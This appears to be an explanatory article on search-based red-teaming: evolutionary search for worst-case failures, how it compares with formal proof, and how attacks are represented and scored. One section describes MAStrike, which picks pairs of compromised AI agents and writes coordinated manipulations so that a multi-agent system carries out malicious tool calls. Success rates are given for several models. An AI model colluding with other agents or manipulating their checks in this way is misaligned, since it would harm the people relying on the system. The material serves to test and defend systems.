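# Search-based red-teaming: finding worst-case attacks with evolutionary search

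## What search-based red-teaming is and when it replaces proof

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a real adversary exploits them or an accident exposes them. The term comes from military exercises, in which a red team plays the enemy against the blue team's plan. In search-based red-teaming, a computer program does most of the attacking. It proposes an attack, runs it against the system or a simulation of it, measures the damage and uses the result to choose the next attack. Engineers use the method on software, vehicles, aircraft, military plans and, more recently, language models and AI agents (programs in which a language model acts through tools).

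*Test and evaluation by genetic algorithms* (Schultz, Grefenstette and De Jong, 1993) describes an early example from the US Naval Research Laboratory. A genetic algorithm, which is a kind of evolutionary algorithm, chose the faults used to test an autonomous vehicle's control software in a simulator. It searched for the smallest set of faults that degraded the vehicle's performance and the largest set that the vehicle could tolerate without significant loss.

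Ten years later the method reached security planning. MITRE, a non-profit American research organisation, experimented with automated red teaming in the early 2000s. In *Analysis of Key Installation Protection using Computerized Red Teaming*, Ranjeet, Hingston and colleagues (2011) credit Upton and McDonald (2003) with first proposing to combine evolutionary algorithms with agent-based simulation, in which many simulated actors each follow their own rules. Upton and McDonald evolved a red team's strategy against a fixed defence of a fixed structure. Ranjeet and colleagues studied a similar problem at sea, where three patrol boats guarded a coast and two to five unarmed boats tried to slip past. With three attackers, the program found a plan in which one boat distracted the patrol while the other two went through.

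### Attacks, scores and budgets

An online shop might issue 40 discount codes and let a customer enter any ten of them in any order. The checkout program applies the codes one after another. Some subtract a fixed sum and others a percentage. The programmers tested each code alone. The owner wants to know how much the shop could lose if a customer combines codes on a basket of goods that the shop bought for £60.

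The checkout program is the system under test. The attack space, written X, is the set of all attacks that the search may try, here every ordered choice of ten codes, and a single member x of that set is a candidate. The damage score D(x) is a number that rises with the harm: £60 minus the price that the checkout charges. A score above zero is a failure, because the shop has then sold below cost. An evaluation is one run of the system against one candidate, in this case one test order, and the budget is the number of evaluations that the owner can afford. The whole problem fits on one line:

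find x in X that maximises D(x).

Here X has 40 × 39 × … × 31 members, or about 3 × 10¹⁵. Testing all of them at a thousand orders a second would take about 97,000 years.

An evolutionary algorithm searches a large space on a small budget by building on its own results. It starts with a population of, say, 100 random sequences of codes and evaluates each one. It then selects parents, favouring the sequences that cost the shop most, and makes new sequences from them. Crossover joins part of one parent to part of another, and mutation makes a small random change, such as swapping two codes. The new sequences replace the old, the program evaluates them, and the loop repeats until the budget runs out. This works only if partial success raises a sequence's score. If two of the codes stack and take off £8 too much, sequences containing both score higher and pass the pair on to offspring, which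 may combine it with a second mistake. If the checkout goes wrong on only one exact sequence and all the others score alike, selection can't guide the search towards it.

### What a found attack proves

Suppose the search finds a sequence of codes that makes the checkout charge £41. The score is 19, and anyone can confirm it with a single test order, without trusting or understanding the search algorithm. The owner now knows that the checkout can fail and that the worst possible loss is at least £19. Every attack found gives a lower bound like this on the worst possible damage.

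A search that finds no failures gives no matching upper bound. If a million test orders all left the shop with a profit, the owner has learned about only those million sequences, roughly one in three billion of those in X, and the next one could be ruinous. Random sampling supports a statistical bound on how often failures occur, but a very rare failure can still be very costly. In an overview of testing methods for autonomous systems, the Stanford AI Lab lists among the open problems how sure one can be that a system is safe when testing has found no failures.

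Upper bounds have to come from trying every candidate or from reasoning about the system. Sometimes the reasoning is very simple. If the checkout never pays money out, the shop cannot lose more than £60 on the basket. The score in the patrol-boat study also has an upper bound. Ranjeet and colleagues multiplied the share of simulated runs in which the attackers reached land by the square of the number of attacking boats, subtracted the average number of boats lost and added the number of boats. With five boats, the score therefore cannot exceed 25 + 5 = 30. The search reliably came close to 30, so its lower bound nearly meets the upper bound, and more searching could hardly have found a worse result for the defence. Each search took 20,000 simulated runs, with 20 candidates in each of 50 generations and 20 runs per candidate to average out chance.

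The lower bound holds only for the system the search ran, so an attack found on simulated boats still has to be checked on real ones. The requirement must also be one that a single run can violate. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. One recorded collision refutes "the car never hits a pedestrian", but no finite recording refutes "the car eventually arrives", since the car might arrive later. Adding a deadline, such as arrival within 100 seconds, makes it possible for a search to find a violation.

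### Any failure, the likeliest failure, or the failure rate

Corso and colleagues write about machines that act in the physical world over time, so their candidate x is a whole sequence of disturbances, such as gusts, sensor errors, and the movements of other road users. Running the system on x produces a sequence of states f(x). The safety property is ψ, and f(x) ∉ ψ means the run violated it. A probability model p(x), which experts write or a program learns from data, gives the likelihood of each sequence in real use. The survey uses this notation to define three tasks.

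Falsification asks for any failure at all:

find x such that f(x) ∉ ψ.

Most-likely failure analysis asks which failure real use would produce most readily:

find the x that maximises p(x), subject to f(x) ∉ ψ.

Failure probability estimation asks how often the system fails:

P_fail = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}],

where the bracketed term equals 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that does not, and E takes the average over disturbances drawn from p.

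For the shop, falsification stops when it finds one order that loses money. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the money-losing combination that customers are most likely to enter, and the failure probability is the share of all orders that lose money. These three results can call for different repairs. A combination that only a determined fraudster would enter adds little to the failure probability but may still lose the most money.

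Evolutionary search suits the first two tasks. For falsification, Corso and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question of whether a run fails with a cost c(x), such as the closest distance between two aircraft, that falls as the run gets closer to a violation. The search then minimises this cost. To find the worst failure, the search continues after it finds the first one. When the goal is the most likely failure, the score measures closeness to failure for candidates that do not fail and p(x) for those that do, so the search moves towards more likely failures.

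Estimating a probability requires a different tool. If a system fails once in ten million runs, plain sampling from p takes many millions of runs to measure the rate. Importance sampling draws instead from a second distribution, q, under which failures are common, and weights each failure by p(x)/q(x) to correct for this. If customers enter a given combination once in a million orders and the tester draws it once in ten, each such failure counts as one hundred-thousandth of a failure. The tester must know q to make this correction. Because an evolutionary algorithm breeds its candidates from earlier winners, testers generally can't calculate the probability that it would produce a given candidate. If 90 of its last 100 candidates fail, that reflects the selection and doesn't measure the failure rate in use. The attacks it finds can still help a tester design a good q.

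### What proof needs

Instead of searching, the shop's owner could try to prove that no sequence of codes makes the shop sell below cost. Suppose the last line of the checkout program charges the larger of the discounted total and the cost of the goods. Anyone who reads that line can see that the shop never sells below cost, without placing a test order. Formal verification makes such arguments rigorous by using software to check each step. A proof covers all 3 × 10¹⁵ sequences at once and provides the upper bound that search cannot.

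Formal verification requires a mathematical model of the system, such as the exact meaning of each instruction in the program. It also requires a written property precise enough that a machine can decide whether a run violates it. Finally, the state space must be tractable, meaning that the prover can cover every situation the system may reach, by brute force or by general argument, in the time available. Corso and colleagues note that formal verification often scales badly to large problems because it considers every possible execution.

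Large learned systems fail the third requirement and usually the second. A neural network's weights describe it completely, so a developer who has them has a model of a kind, but an outside tester of a commercial language model often lacks even the weights. Researchers have proved properties of small networks from their weights, but Corso and colleagues judged networks with millions or billions of parameters generally too large for such techniques. Stating the property formally is harder still. "The aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time" translates directly into logic, but nobody has a formula for "the model never gives dangerous advice".

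Open environments also make proof impractical. Proving that a car will not hit pedestrians requires a model of how pedestrians behave, and if the model assumes that they never step backwards, the proof does not cover one who does. The number of possible histories also grows exponentially with time. A simulator that applies one of ten possible disturbances each second has 10⁶⁰ possible histories after a minute. Search explores the same space, but it only requires running the system and reading off a score. This makes it a black-box method, meaning that it uses the system's inputs and outputs and ignores its internals.

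### How far proof now reaches

AI is quickly moving this boundary for conventional software. Writing a formal proof of a real program used to take experts years, but a small, well-tested program can check one mechanically. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this makes proof-writing unusually well suited to language models, because their hallucinations do no harm when the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again.

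Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests. Fuzzing is itself a search for failures, in which a program feeds a library enormous numbers of automatically varied inputs and checks for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source code, each through an entry point, a small program that passes the input to the library. Anthropic turned each test, which checks for crashes only on the inputs tried, into a theorem that the program will not crash on any input up to a set size.

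EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a theorem about 239 entry points to a library. For each one, the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check that a programmer wrote into the code). There are more than 10 to the power of 150 million such inputs, so fuzzing could not have established this. The theorem assumes a single-threaded program compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design, and relies on a model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. It doesn't cover the library's behaviour through other entry points, or wrong answers that don't cause an assertion to fail.

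While building the project's proofs, Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language report. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. So when an automated search finds no failures in a library, that does not mean the library is sound.

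A week later, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, announced a machine-checked proof covering the whole behaviour of a Linux process that runs a program compiled for 64-bit x86. x86 processors are much more common than RISC-V ones and harder to model. Because the proof covers the compiled program, it also doesn't depend on trusting the compiler.

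A proof doesn't guarantee that its theorem captures what people care about. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification firm, point out in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that no proof checker can determine whether the model matches the real program or whether the property expresses what its users want. They cite a benchmark in which AI-written models of real software scored near 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the actual code. Anthropic's proofs are less exposed to these problems than most because they concern the compiled program itself and a property as simple as "does not crash". A more complex property would leave more room for error.

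In a small experiment described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes ran fuzzers on lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct in the proof language Lean. Almost 106 million runs found no memory errors in the program's own compiled code. They did find a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on and every Lean proof assumes to be correct. They also found a crash in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which nobody had verified. A 156-byte file was enough to trigger either one. Search is therefore still useful around a proved component, and testers can direct it at the code the proof assumes correct or doesn't cover.

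None of these proofs concerns the behaviour of a neural network, and none models a street. For a tester with a particular system in hand, the choice comes down to a short test:

1. Count the candidates and multiply by the time one evaluation takes. If the total fits the budget and the system responds the same way every time, enumerate. The answer is the exact worst case. The shop can try all 60,880 sequences of one, two or three codes in about a minute.
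2. If there are too many, try to write the failure as a formula over the states of the system. Where that succeeds, and a faithful model of the system exists, attempt a proof. AI has made the attempt cheap enough to be worth making on ordinary code that nobody would have considered a few years ago.
3. Search whatever is left: systems too large for a prover, failures that only a judge can recognise, environments that nobody can model fully, and the code and assumptions on which a finished proof rests.

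## Choosing what the attacker may change

A search can find only attacks within the attack space its designer defines. The shop's attack space held every ordered choice of ten discount codes and nothing else. A real customer could also change the basket halfway through or open the checkout in two browser windows at once. A tester who wants to cover these tricks has to add them to the attack space.

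Adding them never lowers the worst case. If X is part of a larger space X′, then

max of D over X ≤ max of D over X′,

because every candidate in X is still available. An attack found in the small space therefore counts against the system in the large one too. Reassurance doesn't carry over in this way, since even a complete enumeration of X leaves the attacks outside it untested.

### What the attacker controls, knows and can spend

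NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists six capabilities that an attacker may have against machine-learning systems that make predictions. An attacker may control part of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code or the inputs to the finished model, or may only be able to send queries and read the answers. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction under which the attacker can alter training examples but not their labels. Each capability defines a different attack space. If a search defeats a spam filter by planting messages in its training data, the result matters only where outsiders can plant messages.

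Attackers, like search methods, can be black-box, which means they see only the system's output. A white-box attacker also knows the system's internals, and a grey-box attacker knows some of them. Black-box attackers differ in how much of the output they see. Suppose a filter blocks a message with 99% confidence, and a change of wording lowers this to 80%. If the attacker sees the confidence, the search keeps the change, but if the attacker sees only the word "blocked", both wordings score the same and the search is on a plateau. Attackers also differ in whether they know the defences. *SoK* (2026), a survey of colluding attackers in machine learning, notes that security researchers assume this knowledge by default, and it calls an attacker without it naive.

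The same survey grades attackers by the number of queries they can send: none, one, a fixed number k, or no limit. A malware author may get a single chance against the classifier on a target machine, while someone with a copy of the model can query it without limit. The attacker's query limit is separate from the tester's budget. The shop's owner might need a million test orders to find a ruinous sequence of codes, but a customer who reads about it on a forum can use it in a single order.

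These choices affect what a result means. If a white-box search, which uses the model's weights, finds an attack, the weakness is real, but an outsider with 50 queries might never discover it. If a black-box search succeeds within 50 queries, such an outsider could do the same. When both searches find nothing, the white-box failure is usually better evidence of safety, because a white-box attacker can do everything the outsider can and also use the weights.

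### Ways to write down a candidate

After the tester chooses the attack space, the search needs a way to store each candidate. Suppose the shop's search stores a list of ten codes. Swapping two codes leaves most of the list intact, and the new sequence will usually cost the shop about as much as the old one. The search could instead shuffle all 3 × 10¹⁵ sequences into a numbered list and store only a row number. Moving from row 5,000 to row 5,001 would then produce an unrelated sequence. Both versions contain the same attacks with the same scores, but in the second, a parent's score doesn't help predict its child's, so evolution does no better than random sampling.

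In the first version, small changes to the genotype (the stored form) cause small changes to the phenotype (what the candidate does). *A condition for the genotype-phenotype mapping* calls this property strong causality, and other researchers call a similar property locality. *The Cost of Becoming* (2026), a study of evolved robots, measures it by making many small mutations of one parent and correlating the mutants' genetic distances from the parent with their distances in phenotype. A tester can run the same check on a hundred mutants before starting the main search.

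Researchers still disagree about how much locality matters. *Optimising Urban Flood Resilience* (2026), which encodes flood defences as bit strings, reports low locality for all its representations and concludes that it is hard to predict whether evolution will beat random search on a given problem. It also cites evidence that locality is not why one binary code outperforms another, though it considers high-locality representations more reliable on average.

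**Vectors of numbers** suit attacks with a fixed set of parameters, and a small change adjusts one of them slightly. Numbers that serve as labels cause problems. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) tests self-driving software with candidates of 11 numbers. Ten describe the starting positions, lanes, headings, speeds and target lanes of two cars. The last is rounded to pick one of a set of recorded manoeuvres. A slightly higher speed usually gives a similar run, but a small step in the last number either changes nothing or selects a recording that may have little in common with the previous one.

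**Sequences of events or faults** change one event at a time, as the search moves, adds or removes it. Many sequences are impossible, however. Van Meerten, Kulahcioglu Ozkan and Panichella (2023), in *Evolutionary Approach for Concurrency Testing of Ripple Blockchain Consensus Algorithm*, looked for bugs that appear only when messages between a payment network's computers arrive in certain orders. An order written in advance might include a message that no computer has sent yet. Their evolutionary search therefore stored a delay of up to four seconds for each type of message between each pair of computers, and applied the delays while the network ran. A mutation changed one delay on average, typically by about 40 milliseconds, which can leave the order unchanged or swap two messages that arrive close together. The tests exposed a previously unknown bug in Ripple's production software that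 left the computers unable to agree.

*DiscoTest*, a thesis on the same problem, checks the locality of such delays with graph edit distance, which counts the edits needed to turn one schedule into another. Similar schedules can still have different outcomes. For example, if two payments draw on the same money, swapping two messages can change which one goes through.

**Programs and formulas** are usually stored as trees. Corso and colleagues describe a search over logical formulas, each of which covers a whole class of failures. For example, a formula might be "the pedestrian speeds up at some point in the first three seconds", and its score is the average over disturbance sequences that fit it. Changing three seconds to four is a small step, but changing "at some point" to "throughout" alters the meaning of everything below it in the tree. Trees are harder to search than vectors, but engineers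 can read the results as explanations.

**Text** has no natural small step, because the number of words changed is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Deleting "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, and a paraphrase can preserve it while replacing every word. One remedy is to have a language model rewrite the text, so that the search can make small changes in meaning even when they require many changes in wording.

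**Coalitions** are sets of hostile participants, and a small change swaps one member for another. The swap changes the attack's effect only slightly if the members contribute separately, but if the attack depends on two particular accomplices, replacing either can remove the effect entirely.

### Counting coalitions

If k of n agents are hostile, the number of possible coalitions is

n! / (k! (n − k)!).

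A tester can choose two hostile agents from ten in 45 ways, and five from 50 in 2,118,760 ways. At one minute per run, trying every coalition would take 45 minutes in the first case and about four years in the second.

The count covers only which agents are hostile. If each of the k hostile agents can behave in b ways, the number of candidates is multiplied by bᵏ. With three behaviours each, the 45 two-agent coalitions become 405 candidates, and the 2.1 million five-agent coalitions become about 515 million. Trying all 45 coalitions therefore finds the exact worst case only among the behaviours tested, and agents that write free text can behave in practically unlimited ways.

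### MAStrike

In systems where many AI agents share a job, *MASTRIKE* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searches for both which agents should act as accomplices and how they should behave. The test systems imitate a bank's customer service, a software company and a sales department. Some agents check each request, and others carry it out if the checks pass. An attack succeeds when the system carries out a malicious request using a sensitive tool it should have refused to use.

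The attacker knows every agent's role and which agents communicate, and can read their messages, but has no access to the models' weights. In the main experiments it controls at most two agents, and never the one that holds the target tool. The success rates therefore apply to a system in which up to two agents are already compromised, and don't measure how hard it is to compromise them.

To choose the pair, MAStrike uses the Shapley value, a game-theory measure of how much each member contributes to a group's result. An agent's Shapley value is the average rise in attack success rate when it joins the hostile coalition, taken over every order in which the agents could join. Suppose a system has two agents, A and B, and attacks succeed 10% of the time when only A is hostile, never when only B is, and 80% of the time when both are. A adds 10 points if it joins first and 80 if it joins second,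 so its value is 45. B adds 0 or 70, so its value is 35. A second measure, the interaction index, captures what the pair achieves beyond their separate effects, here 80 − 10 − 0 = 70 points. MAStrike picks the coalition with the highest sum of Shapley values and pairwise interactions.

The second measure matters because two people with high individual Shapley values don't always make an effective pair. In one data-leak task at the simulated software company, the data engineer and the reliability engineer both had high values but gained little from working together.

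Six of the bank's agents could be hostile, so Xu and colleagues evaluated all 2⁶ = 64 coalitions in that system and sampled coalitions in the two larger ones. For a new task, the program estimates the values from earlier tasks, giving more weight to similar ones. A language model then writes the manipulations for both agents together so their accounts agree. If the attack fails, the model identifies which check blocked it and rewrites the manipulations.

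Xu and colleagues compared MAStrike with four other methods. TAMAS uses handwritten additions to prompts, GCA uses templates for collusion, AutoTransform has a language model rewrite agents' profiles, and AiTM revises its attacks after reflecting on earlier attempts. These four methods generally choose which agents to compromise based on role descriptions. The table shows average attack success rates with two compromised agents, for each model used to run the system.

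| Method | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMAS | 2.3% | 15.3% | 0.0% |
| GCA | 2.8% | 14.0% | 0.0% |
| AutoTransform | 1.0% | 19.4% | 1.0% |
| AiTM | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MAStrike | 55.6% | 51.0% | 61.8% |

MAStrike and AiTM developed their attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 and then reused them on the other two models. AiTM found no attack that worked on Claude, which probably explains why it also scored zero on the other two. MAStrike's attacks succeeded more than half the time on models that its search had never queried, so limiting queries to those models would have given them little protection.

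Extra attempts don't explain a gap this large, since AiTM could also revise its attacks. But MAStrike differs from the other methods both in how it chooses agents and in how it writes the manipulations, so we can't tell from the table how much the Shapley values contribute. Computing them also takes many runs: 64 coalitions on 80 sample tasks would take 5,120. MAStrike's average of 1.48 full runs per attack in the bank tests can't include this preparation. The bank's six agents form only 15 pairs, so a tester interested in a few tasks there could try every pair directly. The Shapley values are more useful in larger systems, or when the same preparation can be used for many new tasks.

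Success rates also varied by type of attack, from 2.5% to 100%. The lowest rates were in the sales department, where the system completed at most 2.5% of its legitimate deal-handling tasks, so some attacks there may have failed because the agents couldn't do the work.

### Validity rules

Validity rules exclude attacks that are physically impossible or irrelevant to the question being tested. In a driving simulator, for example, the easiest way to cause a crash is to swerve into the tested car from a metre away. No driver could avoid that, so we learn nothing about the software from the crash. Which attacks are irrelevant depends on who the attacker might be. A road-safety test can leave out manoeuvres that no sane driver would attempt, but a shop owner has to allow for fraudsters.

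Dynasto applies such rules to a simulated two-lane highway with one adversarial car. After each crash, a program checks the recording. It discards the crash if the adversary cut in too close, braked too close in front, or accelerated in the same lane behind the tested car. For two cars in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

d = (v_f² − v_l²) / 2a + v_f τ + 5 metres,

where v_f and v_l are the speeds of the following and leading cars, a is the braking that both can manage (5 m/s²) and τ is the follower's reaction time (0.2 seconds). If both cars travel at 25 m/s, or 90 km/h, the first term is zero and the safe distance is 10 metres. If the leading car is doing only 20 m/s, it is 32.5 metres.

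Small changes to a rule like this can affect which failures count. An earlier method set the reaction time to zero, which lowers the limit from 10 metres to 5, so a cut-in at 7 metres counts as a fair test. With a reaction time of one second, the limit would be 30 metres. The program would discard a crash after a cut-in at 20 metres, although software that reacts in 0.2 seconds should have avoided it.

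In the experiments, loose rules reduced the number of valid failures found. One earlier method trained an adversary by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) and rewarded every crash equally. With the same budget of 4,000 evaluations, it found fewer valid failures than a genetic algorithm whose adversary could not react to the tested car. Humeniuk and colleagues then changed the reward so that a valid crash earned 30 points and an invalid one lost points in proportion to how far the adversary had intruded on the safe distance. With this reward, the reinforcement learning method found more valid failures than the genetic algorithm.

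Dynasto adds a second step, in which a genetic algorithm varies the starting conditions and replays the adversary's recorded moves while the tested car responds afresh. The program rechecks validity after every run, because a manoeuvre that is fair from one starting position may be unfair from another. With both steps, Dynasto found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the learner alone. In many, the tested car changed lanes without enough room or failed to brake behind a slowing vehicle.

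Rules that are too tight do less visible damage, because testers never see the failures they remove. As written, Dynasto's rules discard a crash if the adversary made a forbidden move at any time before it. If an adversary cut in too close without causing a crash, drove on normally and was later hit when the tested car changed lanes carelessly, the program would still label the crash invalid. The rules also cover only four of the 24 critical scenarios in the international standard they follow. Humeniuk and colleagues calibrated the rules on 50 hand-labelled scenarios. A tester who does the same should include discarded crashes in the sample, because otherwise the calibration will catch only rules that are too loose.

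It is better to build a rule into the representation where possible. The Ripple search never had to reject an impossible message order, because delaying real messages can't produce one.

### Letting the search redesign the scenario

A simulator's settings can also act as unintended validity rules. In *Evolvable Simulations Applied to Automated Red Teaming*, Decraene, Chandramohan and colleagues (2010) studied a simulation in which five boats attack ten anchored merchant ships guarded by seven patrol vessels. Researchers in an earlier study of the scenario had increased the number of waypoints on the attackers' routes by hand and found that three worked best. Decraene and colleagues noticed that the simulation ended before the boats could reach a fourth waypoint, so the time limit may have hidden better attacks.

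The limit rose from 250 to 2,000 time steps, and the search could choose the number of intermediate waypoints, from one to five, their positions, and the boats' aggressiveness, cohesion and determination. In an evolvable simulation like this, the search can change the structure of the scenario as well as its parameters. Each search tried 20,000 of about 10²⁸ possible attacks, simulated each one 30 times, and kept those with the best trade-offs between merchant ships hit and attackers lost.

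In six searches, 137 of the 139 best plans used a single intermediate waypoint, although the researchers had expected complicated routes, with some boats luring the patrols away. They suspected that the anchorage was so small that five boats could cover it without elaborate manoeuvres. To test this, they enlarged it, doubled the number of merchant ships and left only one attacker. Of the 46 best plans in this setup, 43 used two or more intermediate waypoints, and ten used five. On one five-waypoint route, the attacker hit about as many ships as on a two-waypoint route (9.3 against 9.6 on average), but survived 80% of the runs instead of 20%.

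Letting the attacker change a candidate's structure makes the search space larger and some mutations more drastic. Adding a waypoint changes a route much more than moving one by a mile. Corso and colleagues describe a way to separate the two kinds of change when the candidate is a sequence of disturbances. An outer search picks the length of the sequence, and an inner search looks for the worst sequence of that length, so most mutations stay small.

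## Scoring the damage an attack does

Small changes to a candidate help the search only if they change the damage score. If the shop's owner scored each test order 1 for a loss and 0 otherwise, a sequence of codes that brought the price down from £90 to £61 would get the same 0 as one that left it at £90. If the score were £60 minus the price, the two sequences would get −1 and −30, and selection would keep the first.

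### Measuring the distance to failure

Software testers have replaced yes-or-no scores in this way since the 1990s. If a program misbehaves only when an input x equals 42, a yes-or-no check for 42 gives the same result for 43 and 9,000. The distance |x − 42| is 1 for 43 and 8,958 for 9,000, so a search can find the bug by reducing that distance. Testers call it the branch distance because it measures how far an input is from making the program take a particular branch of its code.

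Many conditions have no obvious measure of how close an input came to meeting them. *Advanced White-Box Heuristics for Search-Based Fuzzing of REST APIs* (2023) describes the "flag problem", in which the program compares a piece of text with "Hello" and returns only true or false. "Hallo" and "xyz" then get the same score. A tester who can alter the code can make the comparison return a distance, such as the number of letters that differ.

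Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri (2025) measured how common such plateaus are in *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation*. They repeatedly mutated random tests of 23 web services and recorded the branch distance after every step. Across 7,029 branches, an average of 82% of steps left the score unchanged. Most of the branches depended on a true-or-false value, which gives no gradient. On the 4,437 hardest branches, which neither random mutation nor evolutionary search reached in half of its runs, the average was 98%. The landscape is probably flatter still, because the study left out 2,008 branches whose conditions the tests evaluated but never satisfied.

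However, a score doesn't have to change at every step to be useful. On another 1,047 branches, evolutionary search succeeded in more than half of its runs and random mutation in fewer than half, although 92% of steps left the score unchanged. An evolutionary algorithm can keep a rare improvement and build on it, whereas a random walk soon loses it. So even a coarse score helps, such as a count of the checks an attack on a group of AI agents gets past. If there are three checks, the count gives the search two steps between total failure and success.

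### Turning a safety rule into a number

For machines that move, the rule is usually about quantities that change over time. Corso and colleagues write their rule for two aircraft (never within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at once) in signal temporal logic, a formal language for such requirements. Every formula in this language has a robustness, a number that measures how far a run is from breaking the rule. It follows from a few substitutions:

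- A comparison becomes a margin, so "d_h is at least 500" becomes d_h − 500.
- "Or" takes the larger of two margins, "and" takes the smaller, and "not" reverses the sign.
- "Always" takes the smallest margin over time, and "eventually" takes the largest.

Here d_h is the horizontal separation and d_v the vertical. At each moment the aircraft are safe if d_h is at least 500 or d_v is at least 100, so the margin is

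max(d_h − 500, d_v − 100),

and the robustness of the whole flight is the smallest of these margins. Take a flight with three recorded moments:

| Horizontal (feet) | Vertical (feet) | d_h − 500 | d_v − 100 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 50 | 1,500 | −50 | 1,500 |
| 700 | 90 | 200 | −10 | 200 |
| 450 | 180 | −50 | 80 | 80 |

The flight is safe by 80. If a fourth moment had separations of 480 and 70 feet, its margin would be max(−20, −30) = −20 and the flight would break the rule. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states the general guarantee that a run with positive robustness satisfies the rule and a run with negative robustness violates it. A search for failures therefore tries to lower the robustness, which is the same as raising a damage score equal to minus the robustness. Robustness is still the standard score for falsification,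 according to *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026).

Rules with deadlines work the same way. If a vehicle must come within 10 feet of its goal in the first 100 seconds, the robustness is the largest value of 10 − d during that time, where d is the distance to the goal in feet. A vehicle that gets no closer than 14 feet in those 100 seconds has a robustness of −4.

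Because "always" keeps only the smallest margin, two aircraft that come within 80 feet of the limit for one second get the same score as two that stay that close for ten minutes. If duration matters, the tester has to write it into the rule.

### Quantities on different scales

At the first moment in the table, the vertical separation is only 50 feet, so half of the conditions for a violation already hold. If that separation fell to 20 feet, the margin would still be 1,500, because the larger horizontal term determines it.

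The choice of scale also affects which moment seems the most dangerous. Eighty feet is most of the vertical limit but less than a sixth of the horizontal one. If we divide each term by its limit, the three margins become 3, 0.4 and 0.8, so the second moment now has the smallest margin. Rescaling never changes the sign, so the verdict on the flight stays the same, but a search using the rescaled score would focus on a different part of the flight.

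Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, showed how much the choice of units can harm a search. In one test, a simulated car had to keep its speed below 135 and its engine below 4,780 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds. Breach, an established tool, used an evolutionary algorithm to look for throttle and brake inputs that broke this rule. The researchers then changed only the unit of speed and converted the limit to match, so the car and the rule stayed the same.

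| Speed multiplied by | Successful searches out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 |

With two other speed limits, successes fell from 30 to 0. The rule joins its two parts with "and", so the score is the smaller of the two margins. Multiplying speed by ten enlarges the speed margin, so the smaller margin is usually the engine's. The search used its budget trying to push the engine past 4,780 revolutions, which this car can't do.

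Bringing both quantities to a similar size, the obvious remedy, can make the search worse. Multiplying speed by ten does this, and over five versions of the rule it reduced Breach's average number of successful searches from 11.2 out of 30 to 0.4. Corso and colleagues add that normalising requires the range of each variable, which the tester may not know in advance.

Zhang and colleagues instead ran a separate search on each part of the rule and used a bandit algorithm to divide the budget between them. The algorithm favours the part whose margin has shrunk by the larger fraction, but occasionally returns to the other in case it has become more promising. A speed margin that falls from 60 to 30 has halved, whatever the unit. This method succeeded in about 28 of 30 searches both before and after the rescaling.

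A rule with "or", like the aircraft rule, is violated only when both parts are broken at once, so bringing the aircraft to the same height isn't enough. The program therefore measures each part only at moments when the other is already broken. For example, it would try to reduce the horizontal separation at moments when the vertical separation is under 100 feet. This works only if the search can find such moments easily.

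### Scoring harm to the right party

Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* that a well-behaved score can also reward the wrong thing. In one of their two test environments, two factions of three language-model agents, Blue and Red, moved around an eight-by-eight grid and gathered resources for building projects. The agents could also attack or steal. Each faction followed a "constitution", a short list of plain-language rules that a language model rewrote between generations.

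At first, each faction's score depended on its own projects and survivors, with a penalty for attacking its own members. Blue's rules stayed fixed while Red's evolved for 30 generations. Red's score rose from 0.48 to 0.60 in the first seven generations because Red had become better at building. It was hardly affecting Blue, so the correlation between the two factions' scores was only 0.09. The researchers then subtracted Blue's score from Red's, so that hurting Blue would raise Red's score.

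In any search where the attacker has its own goals, a tester can plot the attacker's score against the target's losses. If the two don't move together, the search isn't selecting for attacks.

### Noisy scores

Many systems respond differently to the same attack each time. *Characterizing warfare in red teaming* (Yang, Abbass and Sarker, 2006) describes the scores in military simulations as highly stochastic, with one configuration producing many outcomes. Researchers usually run each candidate several times and combine the results.

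How to combine the scores from repeated runs depends on which outcome the tester fears. For example, two plans might each try to get five boats past a patrol. Plan A lands one boat in every run, while Plan B lands none in nine runs out of ten and all five in the tenth. A has the higher mean, 1 boat against 0.5, but B does more damage in its worst case, landing five boats against A's one. *On the Robustness of Median Sampling in Noisy Evolutionary Optimization* (2019) considers the median as an alternative to the mean. Rare extreme results have little effect on the median, so a search that used it would usually score B at zero and discard the plan that can land all five boats.

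If a single disaster is unacceptable, the worst run is the better score, but that score depends on the number of runs. Ten runs of plan B have a 65% chance of including a disaster, and 20 runs have an 88% chance. Every candidate should therefore get the same number of runs, and the tester should save each run's random seed (the number that fixes the simulator's chance events) so that anyone can replay the disaster.

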